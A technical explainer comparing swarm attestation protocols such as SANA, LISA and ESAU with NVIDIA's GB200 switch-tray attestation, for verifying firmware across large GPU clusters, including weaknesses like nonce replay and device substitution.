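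B can, however, make the equation fail by withholding a signature or multiplying the result by a random value. The signature scheme partly remedies this, since the verifier can divide out the keys of absent devices and check the rest. The verifier can let B supply the list of absent devices, because the equation fails if the list is false, for example if B lists E as absent but leaves E's signature in the product. B can still drop E's signature and truthfully list it as missing, and the verifier then can't tell whether E is broken or B censored it.

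In the published specification, the verifier always leaves the list of absent keys empty, so one unresponsive device makes the whole check fail. A cluster where hardware breaks every hour needs to use the list. At 0.33 milliseconds per key, allowing for 50 broken GPUs would take about 17 milliseconds.

Random values cause more trouble, because the verifier learns only that the equation has failed. *CoRA* (Diop, Laurent and colleagues, 2020), which presents a later swarm protocol, makes this its main criticism of earlier schemes. An attacker without any keys could spoil every round, and the verifier couldn't trace the interference. A cluster's verifier could narrow down the source by asking for a separate result from each branch, then from each sub-branch of the one that failed. In a binary tree of 10,000 devices, this takes about 13 steps. The verifier would need every device's public key,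 but SANA's owner gives it only the product of those keys.

CoRA replaces signatures with MACs that can also be aggregated and that help the verifier identify the source of a bad value. But the verifier must hold every device's secret key and could therefore forge reports, which makes CoRA unsuitable for inspections between parties who distrust each other. SANA needs one pairing per distinct message, however many devices sign it. Diop and colleagues object that the number of pairings grows with the number of devices, but that applies to ordinary aggregate signatures.

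Under SANA's security theorem, an attacker who controls every interior node and has physically tampered with some of the attested devices has only a negligible chance of hiding altered software on a device it has not tampered with. An extracted key therefore lets the attacker forge reports only for the device it came from. The theorem assumes an honest owner, who signs both the approved list and K. An inspector who suspects the owner would have to draw up both independently.

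The protocol's security argument is a sketch, but the signature scheme has a full proof. The proof shows that anyone who could forge a combined signature could also solve the computational co-Diffie–Hellman problem, which is to compute hᵃ given g, gᵃ and an element h of the other group. It uses gᵃ as an honest device's public key and h as the hash of one message. If the attacker forges a combined signature on that message, dividing out the other signers' contributions leaves hᵃ.

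### Why every device must prove that it has its key

That division is possible only if the attacker knows the secret key behind every public key it has registered. Otherwise, it can easily forge a joint signature. Suppose honest device D has the public key gˣ. The attacker picks a number z and registers a fake device F with the public key gᶻ / gˣ. It doesn't know F's secret key, z − x, but doesn't need it. The product of the two public keys is gᶻ, so H(M)ᶻ passes as a joint signature by D and F, although D has signed nothing. The attacker can include thousands of honest devices in the forged signature by dividing gᶻ by all of their public keys.

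The defence is a proof of possession. When a device registers, it signs a message with its own key alone, which the attacker can't do for F. The device must use a different hash function or a separate set of messages for this signature, so that nobody can pass off a proof as a report. Alternatively, a trusted party can generate all the keys.

A cluster's verifier would have to demand a proof for every attestation key, even when the GPU has certified the key itself. Otherwise, an attacker who had extracted one GPU's identity key could use it to certify a cancelling key, and so forge reports for the whole cluster. For 83,000 GPUs, checking the proofs would take the paper's small cloud server about 26 minutes. The verifier would have to repeat the work after any firmware update that changes the attestation keys.

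### The signatures that accelerators make

NVIDIA's GB200 switch trays, as documented, can't take part in such a scheme. NVIDIA lists five sources of signed measurements in each tray, which cover the firmware of the management controller and the NVLink switches, among other things. All five sign with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm, on the standard elliptic curve P-384. An ECDSA signer divides by a fresh secret number for each signature, so two signatures don't combine into a valid one under a combined key. P-384 also has no practical pairing.

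NVIDIA's GPUs and four of the five sources in the switch tray use the SPDM protocol. *SPDM Specification Version 1.4.0*, published in 2025 by DMTF, the industry body that maintains the protocol, sets out signing rules for six families of algorithms, none of them based on pairings. But it also allows algorithms defined by extensions, so a manufacturer could add a suitable one.

SANA's saving depends on healthy GPUs signing exactly the same message, which would require a new report format as well as a new algorithm. SPDM devices with identical software sign different messages, because the signature covers the whole exchange and DMTF's *SPDM Specification Version 1.1.4* tells the device to include a random value of its own in its response. With 10,000 GPUs, the verifier would have to check 10,000 distinct messages, which would take 82 seconds by SANA's formula. It would also need each GPU's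 random value to reconstruct the message that GPU signed.

NVIDIA could probably provide the key and the format through firmware. The GPU could derive a pairing key from its fused secret, as it does its attestation key. The TyTAN prototype showed that even a small microcontroller can do the signing. But NVIDIA would have to write the firmware, as it would for SEDA's checking code.

A cluster's operator would not need NVIDIA's help if a checking program in each server's confidential virtual machine used its own pairing key to sign SANA's default message on behalf of the server's GPUs. This brings back a trusted intermediary, because anyone who extracts that key or subverts the program can vouch for altered GPUs. The damage is more limited than in SEDA, since each program signs only for the two or four GPUs in its own server, not for other servers. The verifier would also have to attest each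 virtual machine before accepting its key, so the saving would begin only in later rounds.

Even then, the saving would be small. A server processor checks an ECDSA signature in roughly a millisecond, so one core could check a signature from each of 83,000 GPUs in under a minute and a half, and more cores would shorten this. SANA solves a harder problem, in which the verifiers are themselves small devices.

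### After elliptic curves

ECDSA and the pairings in SANA both depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The advisory, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), also refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect systems now in use.

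Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some current cryptography. They did not specify which cryptography, but said that the public was in no immediate danger and that the post-quantum standards were unaffected (Alspach, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*). The New York Times has since reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption*). The companies are withholding their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), so outsiders can't yet judge how badly P-384 or the curves used for pairings are affected.

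Hardware makes the switch to post-quantum signatures harder. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. A GPU could perhaps derive a post-quantum key from its fused secret after a firmware update. But if only its old elliptic-curve identity key can certify the new key, that certification has to happen before attackers can forge the old key's signatures.

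Ordinary attestation reports can already use post-quantum signatures, since SPDM 1.4 supports two such algorithms, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. SANA has no ready replacement for its pairing signatures. *Quantum Disruption* (2025), a survey of how quantum computers would affect blockchains, finds that none of the three post-quantum signature schemes standardised by the US institute NIST can aggregate as pairing signatures do. Blockchains such as Ethereum, which merges thousands of pairing signatures on one message into 96 bytes, have the same problem.

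The closest replacement comes from work for Ethereum on signatures built only from hash functions. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) rates this approach as the most credible candidate, although a combined signature typically takes tens of kilobytes instead of 48 to 96 bytes. The extra size would hardly matter in a cluster. Key management would matter more, because each key consists of many one-time keys, and using one of them twice may let an attacker forge signatures. Each GPU would need a reliable record of the keys it had used, or a fixed rule such as one key for each attestation round. Newer algebraic schemes carry a different risk, which is that new attacks may weaken them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate for post-quantum signatures.

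The survey of blockchains also describes a more general method called a succinct proof. One machine checks all the signatures and produces a short proof that they are valid, which the verifier can check without seeing the signatures. The verifier doesn't need to trust the machine, because the machine can't make a convincing proof of a false statement. In principle this would work with any signature scheme and with signatures on different messages, so it could cover the reports that GPUs already make. But producing the proof takes far more computation than checking the signatures directly, which a cluster's verifier can do itself.

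## LISA and hash trees: passing every report up unchanged

SEDA condenses the reports into totals as they move up the tree, and SANA condenses them into a combined signature. The simplest alternative is to pass every report up unchanged. *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation* (Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2017) presents two protocols that show the overhead of doing this. In LISA-α, devices forward each report as it arrives, while in LISA-s, each device waits for its children's results and sends up a single bundle.

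Both protocols defend against the software-only attacker, who may also read, change or delete messages on the network. Physical attacks are out of scope.

### Forwarding at once or waiting for children

A round of LISA-α runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a request to one or more devices. The request contains a sequence number, higher than any before it, and a MAC over that number. The sequence number does the work of a nonce.
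2. A device that receives the request checks the number and the MAC. It records the sender as its parent, puts its own name in the sender field and broadcasts the request to its neighbours.
3. The device measures its software and sends its parent a report with its name, its parent's name, the sequence number and the software hash. A MAC covers everything except the parent's name.
4. When a report arrives from further down, the device checks only that the sequence number is current, then passes the report to its own parent.
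5. The verifier starts with every device on a "no reply" list. As reports arrive, it checks each MAC and hash and moves the device to a list of passes or a list of failures. It stops when every device has answered or the time limit expires.

The published pseudo-code for LISA-α contains an error. According to the text, a device must reject any sequence number it has already seen, but the code rejects only numbers lower than the latest one. Two neighbours running that code would keep triggering each other with the same sequence number.

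In LISA-s, a device first acknowledges the request, so its parent knows which children to wait for. A child's report lists the devices below the child that have passed, with a MAC that the parent checks. It contains no software hash. Once its children have answered or timed out, the parent merges their lists and hashes its own software. If the hash matches a reference value in its protected memory, the parent sends up the merged list with its own MAC. If not, it raises an error and sends nothing.

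A device in LISA-s waits for its children before measuring itself, because an earlier measurement would miss malware that arrived during the wait. Devices lower in the tree stop waiting sooner than those above them. If every device had the same time limit, one silent device would make every device above it time out, and the verifier wouldn't learn what had happened.

Suppose B, the parent of D and E in the seven-device network, is running altered firmware. In LISA-α, the verifier receives six good reports and one bad one, which includes the hash of B's altered firmware. In LISA-s, B's protected code sends nothing, so A's list names only C, F and G, and the verifier can't tell B apart from its two healthy children. Malware on B could cause similar confusion in LISA-α by dropping the reports from D and E, but it couldn't turn them into failing reports.

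### Bytes near the root

A LISA-α report is 79 bytes, including a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte MAC. A device with *z* devices below it sends *z* + 1 reports and one 43-byte request, for a total of 122 + 79*z* bytes. In LISA-s, each device below adds only a four-byte name, and the total is 109 + 4*z* bytes.

| Device | Devices below it | Sent in LISA-α | Sent in LISA-s |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F or G | 0 | 122 bytes | 109 bytes |
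| B or C | 2 | 280 bytes | 117 bytes |
| A | 6 | 596 bytes | 133 bytes |
| Root of an 83,000-device tree | 82,999 | 6.6 MB | 332 kB |

The few devices near the root therefore relay the most reports. This is a serious drawback for battery-powered sensors, and Carpent and colleagues give it as their reason for designing LISA-s. A training cluster has the bandwidth to spare, even though a GPU's report is dozens of times longer than 79 bytes.

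Carpent and colleagues tested both protocols in an emulator that runs each device as a small virtual machine with a real Linux network stack. They placed up to 40 devices at random in a 1,500 by 800 metre area, with Wi-Fi links between devices within 200 metres of each other. They replaced the cryptography with delays based on a Raspberry Pi 2. Each result is an average over 30 random layouts.

LISA-α sent about as much data per device as LISA-s in swarms of five, and three times as much in swarms of 40. But LISA-s took twice as long when each device had 1 MB of memory to measure, and eight times as long with 100 MB. Hashing 100 MB takes a Raspberry Pi 2 about 4.3 seconds. In LISA-α, the devices hash their memory almost simultaneously, whereas in LISA-s each parent starts after its children have finished, so the delays add up along every branch. Both protocols used about the same processor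 time per device.

Forty devices are too few to show how either protocol would behave in a cluster, and collisions on a shared radio channel have no close equivalent on switched cables. LISA-s would still be more complex than LISA-α in a cluster, however. LISA-α adds seven lines to the 262 lines of code that attest a single device, and LISA-s adds 59. LISA-s also needs protected memory for the list of descendants, four bytes for each device in the swarm.

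### Whose key vouches for a device

In LISA-α, the MAC that D computes reaches the verifier unchanged. If B alters D's hash on the way, the MAC no longer matches. The verifier can therefore accept D's report without any information about B's software.

As published, though, both protocols use a single master key that every device shares with the verifier. Carpent and colleagues argue that if nobody can extract a key from a device, this is as safe as giving each device its own key, because malware can't read the key on any device. An attacker who extracts the master key can impersonate every device and the verifier.

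Giving each device its own key to share with the verifier fixes this for LISA-α with almost no other change. An attacker who steals B's key can then forge reports only from B. The verifier could still forge reports itself, so Carpent and colleagues prefer public-key signatures when the verifier is not fully trusted. Unlike SANA, relaying can use the signed reports from NVIDIA's GPUs as they are.

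The verifier can also store a signed report after the round and show it to someone else, who can check the signature again. A list from LISA-s is weaker evidence, even with individual signatures, because B signs the list that names D and E. An attacker with B's key can add both names without contacting either device, just as it can invent totals in SEDA.

A drawback of LISA-α's simplicity is that an attacker can inject fake reports with the current sequence number, and every device on the way to the root will pass them on. LISA-s stops them at the first parent. A cluster that relayed signed reports could have its collectors filter them by checking signatures, while the verifier still checked every signature itself. A collector that skipped or falsified the check could then waste bandwidth or lose reports, but it couldn't get a false report accepted.

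### How much the verifier learns

Carpent and colleagues proposed a scale, which they call Quality of Swarm Attestation, for comparing what different protocols tell the verifier.

| Level | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Binary | One yes-or-no answer for the whole swarm |
| Intermediate | Something between an answer and a list, such as the number of devices that passed |
| List | Which devices passed |
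| Full | Which devices passed and how they are connected |

Both versions of LISA produce lists. LISA-s can also work at the other levels of detail if devices send up a single bit, a count or a nested list that reproduces the tree. In a mostly healthy swarm, a list of the devices that failed is shorter. Another option is to ask for one bit first and run a more detailed round only after a failure.

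LISA-α can also collect the topology, since each report names the device's parent. But no MAC protects the sender's name in a request, so an attacker on the network can make a device record the wrong parent. To prevent this, Carpent and colleagues suggest adding another MAC to each forwarded request. In a later review of 40 protocols, Ahmadi and colleagues knew of none that implemented the full level.

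The scale leaves out two things that matter in a cluster. It has no level for learning what software a failed device was running, which LISA-α reveals and LISA-s does not. It also doesn't reflect whom the verifier has to trust. Both protocols score "list", although the list comes from the devices themselves in LISA-α and from their parents in LISA-s.

In 2024, Ahmadi and colleagues added more exact definitions of what a result means. A protocol has weak correctness if every device it reports as healthy was healthy at some point in the round. Strong correctness also requires that every device it reports as unhealthy was unhealthy. A result is synchronous if all the verdicts were true at the same moment.

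By these definitions, both versions of LISA are designed to give strong but asynchronous results about individual devices. The "synchronous" in LISA-s's full name means only that parents wait for their children, so malware that moves between devices could still escape detection. Strong correctness is useful where hardware breaks every hour. LISA-α achieves it by distinguishing "failed" from "no reply", so a GPU with a dead power supply isn't listed as compromised.

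Ahmadi and colleagues also put their definitions into Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols automatically, and tested a protocol called SIMPLE+. With two devices and up to two rounds, SIMPLE+ satisfied weak correctness. It failed strong correctness because it treats silent devices as unhealthy. LISA has not been checked this way, and its own security analysis is informal. A protocol that only relays reports needs less proof than SEDA, however, because if attestation of a single device is sound, an interior node that only carries reports can't make an altered device pass.

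Relaying also works with other ways of taking measurements. Ahmadi and colleagues list a combination of LISA-α with ERASMUS, in which devices measure themselves without waiting for a request and LISA-α gathers the results later. A protected random number generator picks the measurement times, because malware that could predict them might delete itself before each measurement and return afterwards.

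### A proxy that checks on the owner's behalf

*ESAU*, from October 2026, falls between relaying and aggregation. Its interior nodes pass on every device's firmware hash but merge the MACs with XOR, an operation that combines two strings of bits into one of the same length. A cloud service at the top recomputes the MACs from the hashes and keys it holds, XORs them and compares the result with the merged MAC. If the two differ, the service can't tell which device caused the mismatch, so the paper suggests keeping logs and checkpoints to narrow it down.

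The paper's title calls the cloud service an "untrusted" proxy verifier, but the threat model assumes that the service follows the protocol and that attackers haven't compromised it. The threat it considers is that the service's administrators might use the data they store to log in to devices without the owner's permission. The design doesn't address a collector that tries to deceive the verifier.

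It does give the owner one check that bypasses the service. Each device has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores a secret and releases it only while the device's software measurements match those from its setup. The device needs this secret to compute a new session key in each round. The owner computes the same key independently and tries to use it. If the service has reported an altered device as healthy, the device won't have the right key.

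A simulated round with 100,000 devices took 3.2 seconds in a binary tree, 2.1 seconds with four children per node and 1.7 seconds with eight. The simulation used delays measured on a Raspberry Pi 4. A single attestation on that device takes about half a second, nearly all of it spent waiting for the TPM to release the secret. SEDA was faster in the same simulation because it doesn't use a TPM.

These figures are probably optimistic. *ESAU* also reports 5.3 seconds for a single path five layers deep. A tree of 100,000 devices with eight children per node has seven levels, so it should take longer than that path, yet its reported time is only about a third as long. But the proposal recommends attesting only every 30 to 60 minutes, so an error of a few seconds would make little difference.

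### Committing to reports with a hash tree

A collector can keep the reports and at first send only a short value that would reveal any later change to them. LISA-s uses a simple form of this idea to save protected memory. A device can keep its list of descendants in ordinary memory and only a hash of the list in protected memory. If malware edits the list, it no longer matches the hash.

A single hash of a long list has a drawback, which is that anyone checking one entry needs the whole list. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, removes it. Suppose a collector has eight signed reports, R₁ to R₈. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining values end to end, it computes:

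- eight leaves: h₁ = H(R₁), h₂ = H(R₂), and so on to h₈
- four hashes of pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆) and h₇₈ = H(h₇ ‖ h₈)
- two hashes of halves: h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)
- the root hash: r = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

The collector publishes r, which is 32 bytes long. If the verifier later asks for R₃, the collector sends the report with three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The verifier then works its way up:

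1. It hashes R₃ to get h₃.
2. It hashes h₃ ‖ h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. It hashes h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄ to get h₁₋₄.
4. It hashes h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈ and compares the result with r.

The collector could substitute a different report for R₃ only by finding two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible with a sound hash function. In practice, designers also give leaves and interior hashes different prefixes, so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as a report.

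The proof grows by one hash each time the number of reports doubles. For 83,000 reports, the proof is 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. These hash trees are separate from the spanning tree that carries the messages, and a single collector can build a hash tree over all the reports it holds.

The root hash commits the collector to a set of reports but doesn't prove that they are valid. A collector could build a correct tree over eight blank files, and every proof would work. It could also include last week's reports, enter one report twice or leave one out. The verifier still has to open each report it relies on and check its signature, nonce and measurements. It also has to compare the names with its inventory.

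A verifier can detect widespread problems by opening a small random sample of reports. If 1 per cent of 83,000 reports are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one report is bad, that chance falls below half a per cent, and the verifier would need to open 78,850 reports to reach 95 per cent. An attacker who needs only a few altered GPUs would probably escape a spot check. Sampling also saves little time, because checking every signature is quick.

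The root hash is more useful as a record. A verifier can store the 32-byte root from each round and demand any of the reports months later. The collector may refuse or claim to have lost them, but it can't rewrite them. The verifier has to receive the root before it reveals which reports it wants. Everyone who relies on the record should also compare roots, since a dishonest collector could give different roots to different people.

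### Letting devices check that they were counted

The devices themselves can detect some problems that a root hash doesn't rule out. *Secure Hierarchical In-Network Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (Chan, Perrig and Song, 2006) presented a way to add up sensor readings over a tree in which any number of nodes may be malicious. The interior nodes must first commit to their intermediate sums, and each sensor then verifies that the total includes its own reading. Counts, averages and medians reduce to the same procedure.

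Applied to attestation, the idea would work roughly like this with eight devices:

1. The root of trust in each device submits a 1 if the device's software is approved and a 0 if it isn't.
2. The collector builds a hash tree in which every node also holds two totals, the passes and the devices below it. Each hash covers the totals as well as the hashes of the two children.
3. The verifier receives the root and sends it, signed, to all eight devices, so that they all check the same one.
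4. Each device receives the three hashes it needs, with their totals, and recomputes the path from its own entry to the root. It rejects any total that is negative or larger than the number of devices it covers.
5. If everything agrees, the device sends the verifier a MAC as confirmation. Interior nodes can merge these MACs with XOR, as in *ESAU*.

Suppose device 3 has altered software, and the collector tries to report eight passes instead of seven. If the collector records a 1 for device 3, that device computes a different root from its own 0 and withholds its confirmation. If the collector keeps the 0 but adds the extra pass higher up, the sums on the path no longer agree, and the devices below that point detect the mismatch. Adding an imaginary ninth device also fails, because the verifier expects eight devices.

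An attacker with device 3's key can still submit a false 1 for that device and confirm it. Chan and colleagues guarantee only that an attacker gains nothing from falsifying intermediate sums beyond what it could achieve by reporting false values from the devices it controls. SEDA does not provide this guarantee.

The method also keeps traffic from piling up near the root. Chan and colleagues show that the traffic at any node grows at most in proportion to Δ log² *n*, where Δ is the largest number of links at a node and *n* is the number of devices. Under relaying, the traffic at the root grows in proportion to *n*. For 83,000 devices, log² *n* is about 267 with base-2 logarithms.

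In a cluster, this saving would have major drawbacks. Each GPU would need new protected code to receive the root and check its path. One broken GPU would invalidate the merged confirmation, and the verifier couldn't tell from it which GPU was broken. The verifier would also still need an inventory of the GPUs that should send confirmations.

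## NVIDIA's GB200 rack: a management controller collects signed reports

NVIDIA's GB200 racks already support a form of relaying. In each switch tray, the management controller collects reports signed by other components and passes them unchanged to an outside verifier. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2023) describes the procedure. NVIDIA revises this guide often. Version 5.0 is dated 4 March 2026, and version 6.0 has followed.

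### Six signers in one switch tray

A switch tray contains two NVSwitch chips, which carry the traffic between the rack's GPUs. It also has a management controller, an FPGA (a chip whose circuits NVIDIA can rearrange by loading a new file) and a server processor that runs NVOS, the tray's operating system. In version 5.0, NVIDIA lists these sources of signed measurements:

| Signer | Per tray | What it measures |
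|---|---|---|
| Root of trust of the management controller | 1 | The controller's firmware |
| Root of trust of the FPGA | 1 | The file that configures the FPGA |
| Root of trust of the processor's start-up firmware | 1 | That firmware, known as UEFI |
| Root of trust of an NVSwitch | 2 | The switch chip's firmware |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | 1 | The NVOS bootloaders and some UEFI settings |

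All six use SHA-384 hashes and ECDSA signatures on the P-384 curve. Each has its own private key, which no other component can read, and a certificate chain that leads to NVIDIA, much as a GPU does.

The five roots of trust are external, meaning separate from the components they protect. Each component stores two copies of its firmware in flash memory. The root of trust measures both copies and its own firmware.

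The controller is therefore checked too, though many collectors in a cluster might not be. If an attacker installs altered firmware on it, its root of trust will sign a hash that doesn't match the expected one. But the root of trust measures only what is in flash memory, so the measurement won't change if an attacker takes over the running controller through a software flaw without writing to flash.

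### From the component to the verifier

The reports travel under two DMTF standards. Inside the tray, the controller uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), in which a requester asks a responder for its certificates and signed measurements. Outside the tray, the verifier uses Redfish, a web interface for managing servers. One collection runs as follows:

1. The verifier logs in to the Redfish server on the controller's own Ethernet port and asks which components it can attest. The controller returns five names, one for each external root of trust.
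2. For each component, the verifier downloads the certificate chain. A root of trust keeps its chains in numbered slots, and NVIDIA's is in slot 0.
3. The verifier requests signed measurements. It supplies a nonce, the slot number and a code that selects all measurements.
4. The controller opens a background task and sends the root of trust an SPDM request. The root of trust signs the measurements together with the nonce.
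5. The verifier checks the status of the task until it has finished, then downloads the result. This has four fields: the signed data, the hash algorithm, the signature algorithm and a version number.
6. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the reference values.

NVIDIA publishes the reference values as signed files and expects some customers to write their own verifiers. The files describe a tray when no update is in progress. According to NVIDIA, one set of values covers both NVSwitches because they should run the same firmware except briefly during updates. The two flash copies of a component's firmware also share one value. A verifier that requests a report during an update may therefore find a mismatch in a tray that has not been tampered with, so it should request another report before raising an alarm.

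NVIDIA calls the controller a "central aggregator", but it doesn't merge signatures or issue verdicts, and none of the four fields shows whether the component passed. The tree has only three levels, with the verifier at the top, the controller below it and the five roots of trust as leaves. NVIDIA's guide has no collector for a whole rack, so the verifier contacts each of the nine switch trays separately.

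The controller thus reduces five connections to one and leaves all the checking to the verifier. In NVIDIA's standard layout, 83,000 GPUs fill about 1,150 racks, which have more than 10,000 switch trays and about 62,000 signers. One processor core could check one signature from each signer in about a minute.

### The TPM's separate path

The TPM records how the tray's processor started. During start-up, the firmware measures each piece of software and adds the result to a register in the TPM called a PCR. Nothing can write to a PCR directly. The TPM only extends it, by the rule

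new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Malware that starts later can add to the register but can't remove an earlier entry. The TPM responds to a verifier's request with a quote, which is a signed statement containing the register values and a nonce. In version 4.0 of the guide, NVIDIA supported two registers, which cover the core UEFI firmware, its drivers and the security settings.

The verifier requests the quotes from NVOS over two network ports that lead to the tray's main processor, bypassing the management controller. A subverted controller therefore can't withhold a quote, although it can cut the power. NVOS could still withhold one.

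A verifier can also get the SPDM reports through NVOS, but they probably still pass through the controller, because NVIDIA describes the SPDM measurements as responses to requests that the controller sends.

A larger gap is that NVIDIA lists no measurement of NVOS beyond its bootloaders. NVOS includes the Fabric Manager (NVIDIA, 2025, DGX GB200 user guide), which sets up the routes between the rack's GPUs. A sound bootloader may refuse to start an altered operating system, but the signed reports contain no hash that would let a verifier check the Fabric Manager itself.

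### What is public about the compute trays

NVIDIA does not seem to have published an equivalent guide for the compute trays, which contain the GPUs. The DGX user guide gives Redfish commands for controlling a compute tray's power, updating firmware, managing accounts and clearing logs, but none for requesting signed measurements.

The commands show that a compute tray has two controllers, the ordinary management controller and a host management controller, each with its own external root of trust. They also show that administrators reach both through the ordinary one. If attestation reports take the same route, some pass through two collectors before leaving the tray. NVIDIA has written a detailed specification of GB200 firmware, but NVIDIA's *Collateral References* gives only its document number in NVOnline, the company's portal for partners.

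Public documents cover much of the tray's network hardware. Each compute tray has two BlueField-3 cards, network cards with their own processors and management controllers, and NVIDIA documents the same combination of SPDM and Redfish for them. The tray's four ConnectX-7 network adapters also support attestation over SPDM.

For GPUs, NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a route that starts in a confidential virtual machine on the host and doesn't involve the management controller. Gu and colleagues reconstructed this procedure on an H100. An outsider can therefore study how a GB200 controller relays reports about switches, but not whether it can relay reports about GPUs.

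### What a subverted controller can do

Suppose an attacker controls a switch tray's management controller but has no other component's key. The verifier sends a new nonce with every request.

| What the controller tries | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Change a measurement in another component's report | Fails, because the signature no longer matches |
| Write a report for another component | Fails without that component's key |
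| Return an old report | Fails, because the nonce is wrong |
| Leave a component off the list | Works unless the verifier knows that there should be five |
| Never finish the task | Works, but the verifier sees that a report is missing |
| Hold a request for a while before passing it on | Works unless the verifier sets a time limit |
| Send the request to a similar component elsewhere | Works unless the verifier knows which key to expect |

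The controller could help an attacker by holding a request. If one of the NVSwitches has altered firmware, the controller could wait to ask for the measurements until the attacker has restored the approved version. The report would be genuine and carry the right nonce. NVIDIA documents no deadline for the background task, so the verifier has to choose one based on how long healthy trays take. A tight deadline will also flag some trays that are merely slow.

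The controller can't forge a clean report about itself either. If an attacker alters its stored firmware, its own root of trust will sign the hash of the altered firmware, so the attacker has to suppress or replace that report. As in any relaying scheme, an extracted key lets the attacker forge reports about only one component.

### Who chooses the nonce

The NVOS command for generating SPDM measurements takes an optional nonce. If the user omits it, the management controller generates one. This is convenient for an administrator who wants to check the firmware quickly, but a verifier who doesn't trust the controller must supply the nonce to know that the measurements are fresh.

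A dishonest controller could exploit this by replaying old reports. On Monday, while an NVSwitch is healthy, the controller picks a nonce, obtains a signed report and stores it. On Tuesday, the attacker alters the switch's firmware. On Wednesday, a verifier requests measurements without supplying a nonce, and the controller returns Monday's report and nonce. The signature is valid, the measurements match the reference values, and the verifier can't tell that the nonce is two days old. The controller could also evade a verifier that checks for repeated nonces by storing hundreds of such reports and using each one once.

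If the verifier supplies a random 256-bit nonce, no stored report will contain it. The verifier must check that the signed data contains its nonce, since the controller can write anything outside that data. The TPM command avoids the problem because it requires a nonce as an argument.

NVIDIA's guide lets whoever invokes the Redfish action choose the nonce. In a large cluster, the caller may be the operator's own collection software, and the operator could then store old reports just as the controller could. The nonce therefore has to come from the party that will rely on the result. Intel Trust Authority, a service in which Intel checks attestation reports for customers, has a similar weakness. In its GPU-only mode, client software on the attested side generates the nonce (Intel, 2026).

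If a verifier uses one nonce for a whole round and takes half an hour to work through the racks, the operator can learn the nonce from the first rack and immediately use it to collect a report from the last one. The operator then has almost half an hour to alter the last rack before handing over the report. The verifier can prevent this by using a separate nonce for each request and revealing it only when it sends that request.

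### Genuine reports from the wrong device

A fresh nonce shows that some genuine device signed the report recently, but not that the device is the one in the rack. Suppose an NVSwitch in tray 7 has altered firmware, and the attacker keeps a healthy spare switch tray of the same model in a storeroom. When the verifier's request arrives, the controller of tray 7 forwards the nonce to the spare, which signs a report containing it. The controller then returns that report with the spare's certificates. The certificate chain leads to NVIDIA, the nonce is correct and every measurement matches.

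*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes the same problem for clients that connect to a private cloud service. A client can check both the server's identity and its attestation and still be deceived if the two checks concern different machines. An attacker's machine can then read the client's request and forward it to the genuine service, so the client gets the answer it expects and does not detect the attack.

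A verifier can catch the simple form of substitution with an inventory that lists the public key for each position. The spare has a different key from the switch in tray 7, so its report would fail. NVIDIA's reference values don't help here, because they leave out serial numbers so that one file can serve every tray of a model. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value, but a verifier worried about substitution should compare the serial numbers with its inventory.

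NVIDIA's open-source software for running large sites, NCX Infra Controller, shows how an operator might compile that inventory. The operator supplies a list of expected machines, including the network address of each management controller. The software then contacts every controller and collects serial numbers. It matches each BlueField card to its host by finding a serial number that appears both in the card's own data and in the host's list of installed devices. It postpones processing a host if the number of cards it has found differs from the number the host reports.

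This matching catches cabling mistakes and missing parts. It is weaker against fraud because the documented matching uses ordinary Redfish data rather than signed measurements, so a compromised controller could report any serial number.

Even a perfect list of keys doesn't prevent one form of substitution. An attacker could move the genuine switches of tray 7 to the storeroom, keep them powered, and install other hardware in the rack. The genuine switches would then answer every request from the storeroom, signing with the expected keys. The verifier is unlikely to detect the move from response times, because a message crosses a data centre in well under a millisecond, while the controller collects measurements in a background task whose duration varies.

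### Tying components together

To close this gap, a design needs evidence that the reporting devices belong to the same machine, or at least that they are the devices doing the work. Putting one device's report inside another's partly closes the gap. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, a commercial service called Targon. Targon rents out GPUs in anonymous owners' machines, so its designers have to assume that the owner of the hardware is hostile.

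Each Targon machine runs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor. The processor's signed report, called a quote, covers the hashes of the software that started the virtual machine and has a field for extra data. About every 72 minutes, a round takes place:

1. A validator, one of several independent parties that watch the machines, sends a nonce.
2. Software in the virtual machine obtains a signed report on all attached GPUs.
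3. The software combines the GPU report with details of the machine and places them in the quote's extra-data field. The quote also covers the nonce, and the processor signs it.
4. The validator passes the quote to Targon's key broker, which sends it to Intel Trust Authority. Intel returns a signed statement that the quote is genuine.
5. The key broker checks Intel's signature, compares the virtual machine's measurements with the expected ones and validates the GPU report. If anything fails, the machine gets no more work.

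The extra-data field of an Intel quote holds only 64 bytes, too few for a GPU report. Targon presumably stores a hash of the report there and sends the report alongside the quote. The hash still prevents anyone from replacing the GPU report after the processor has signed.

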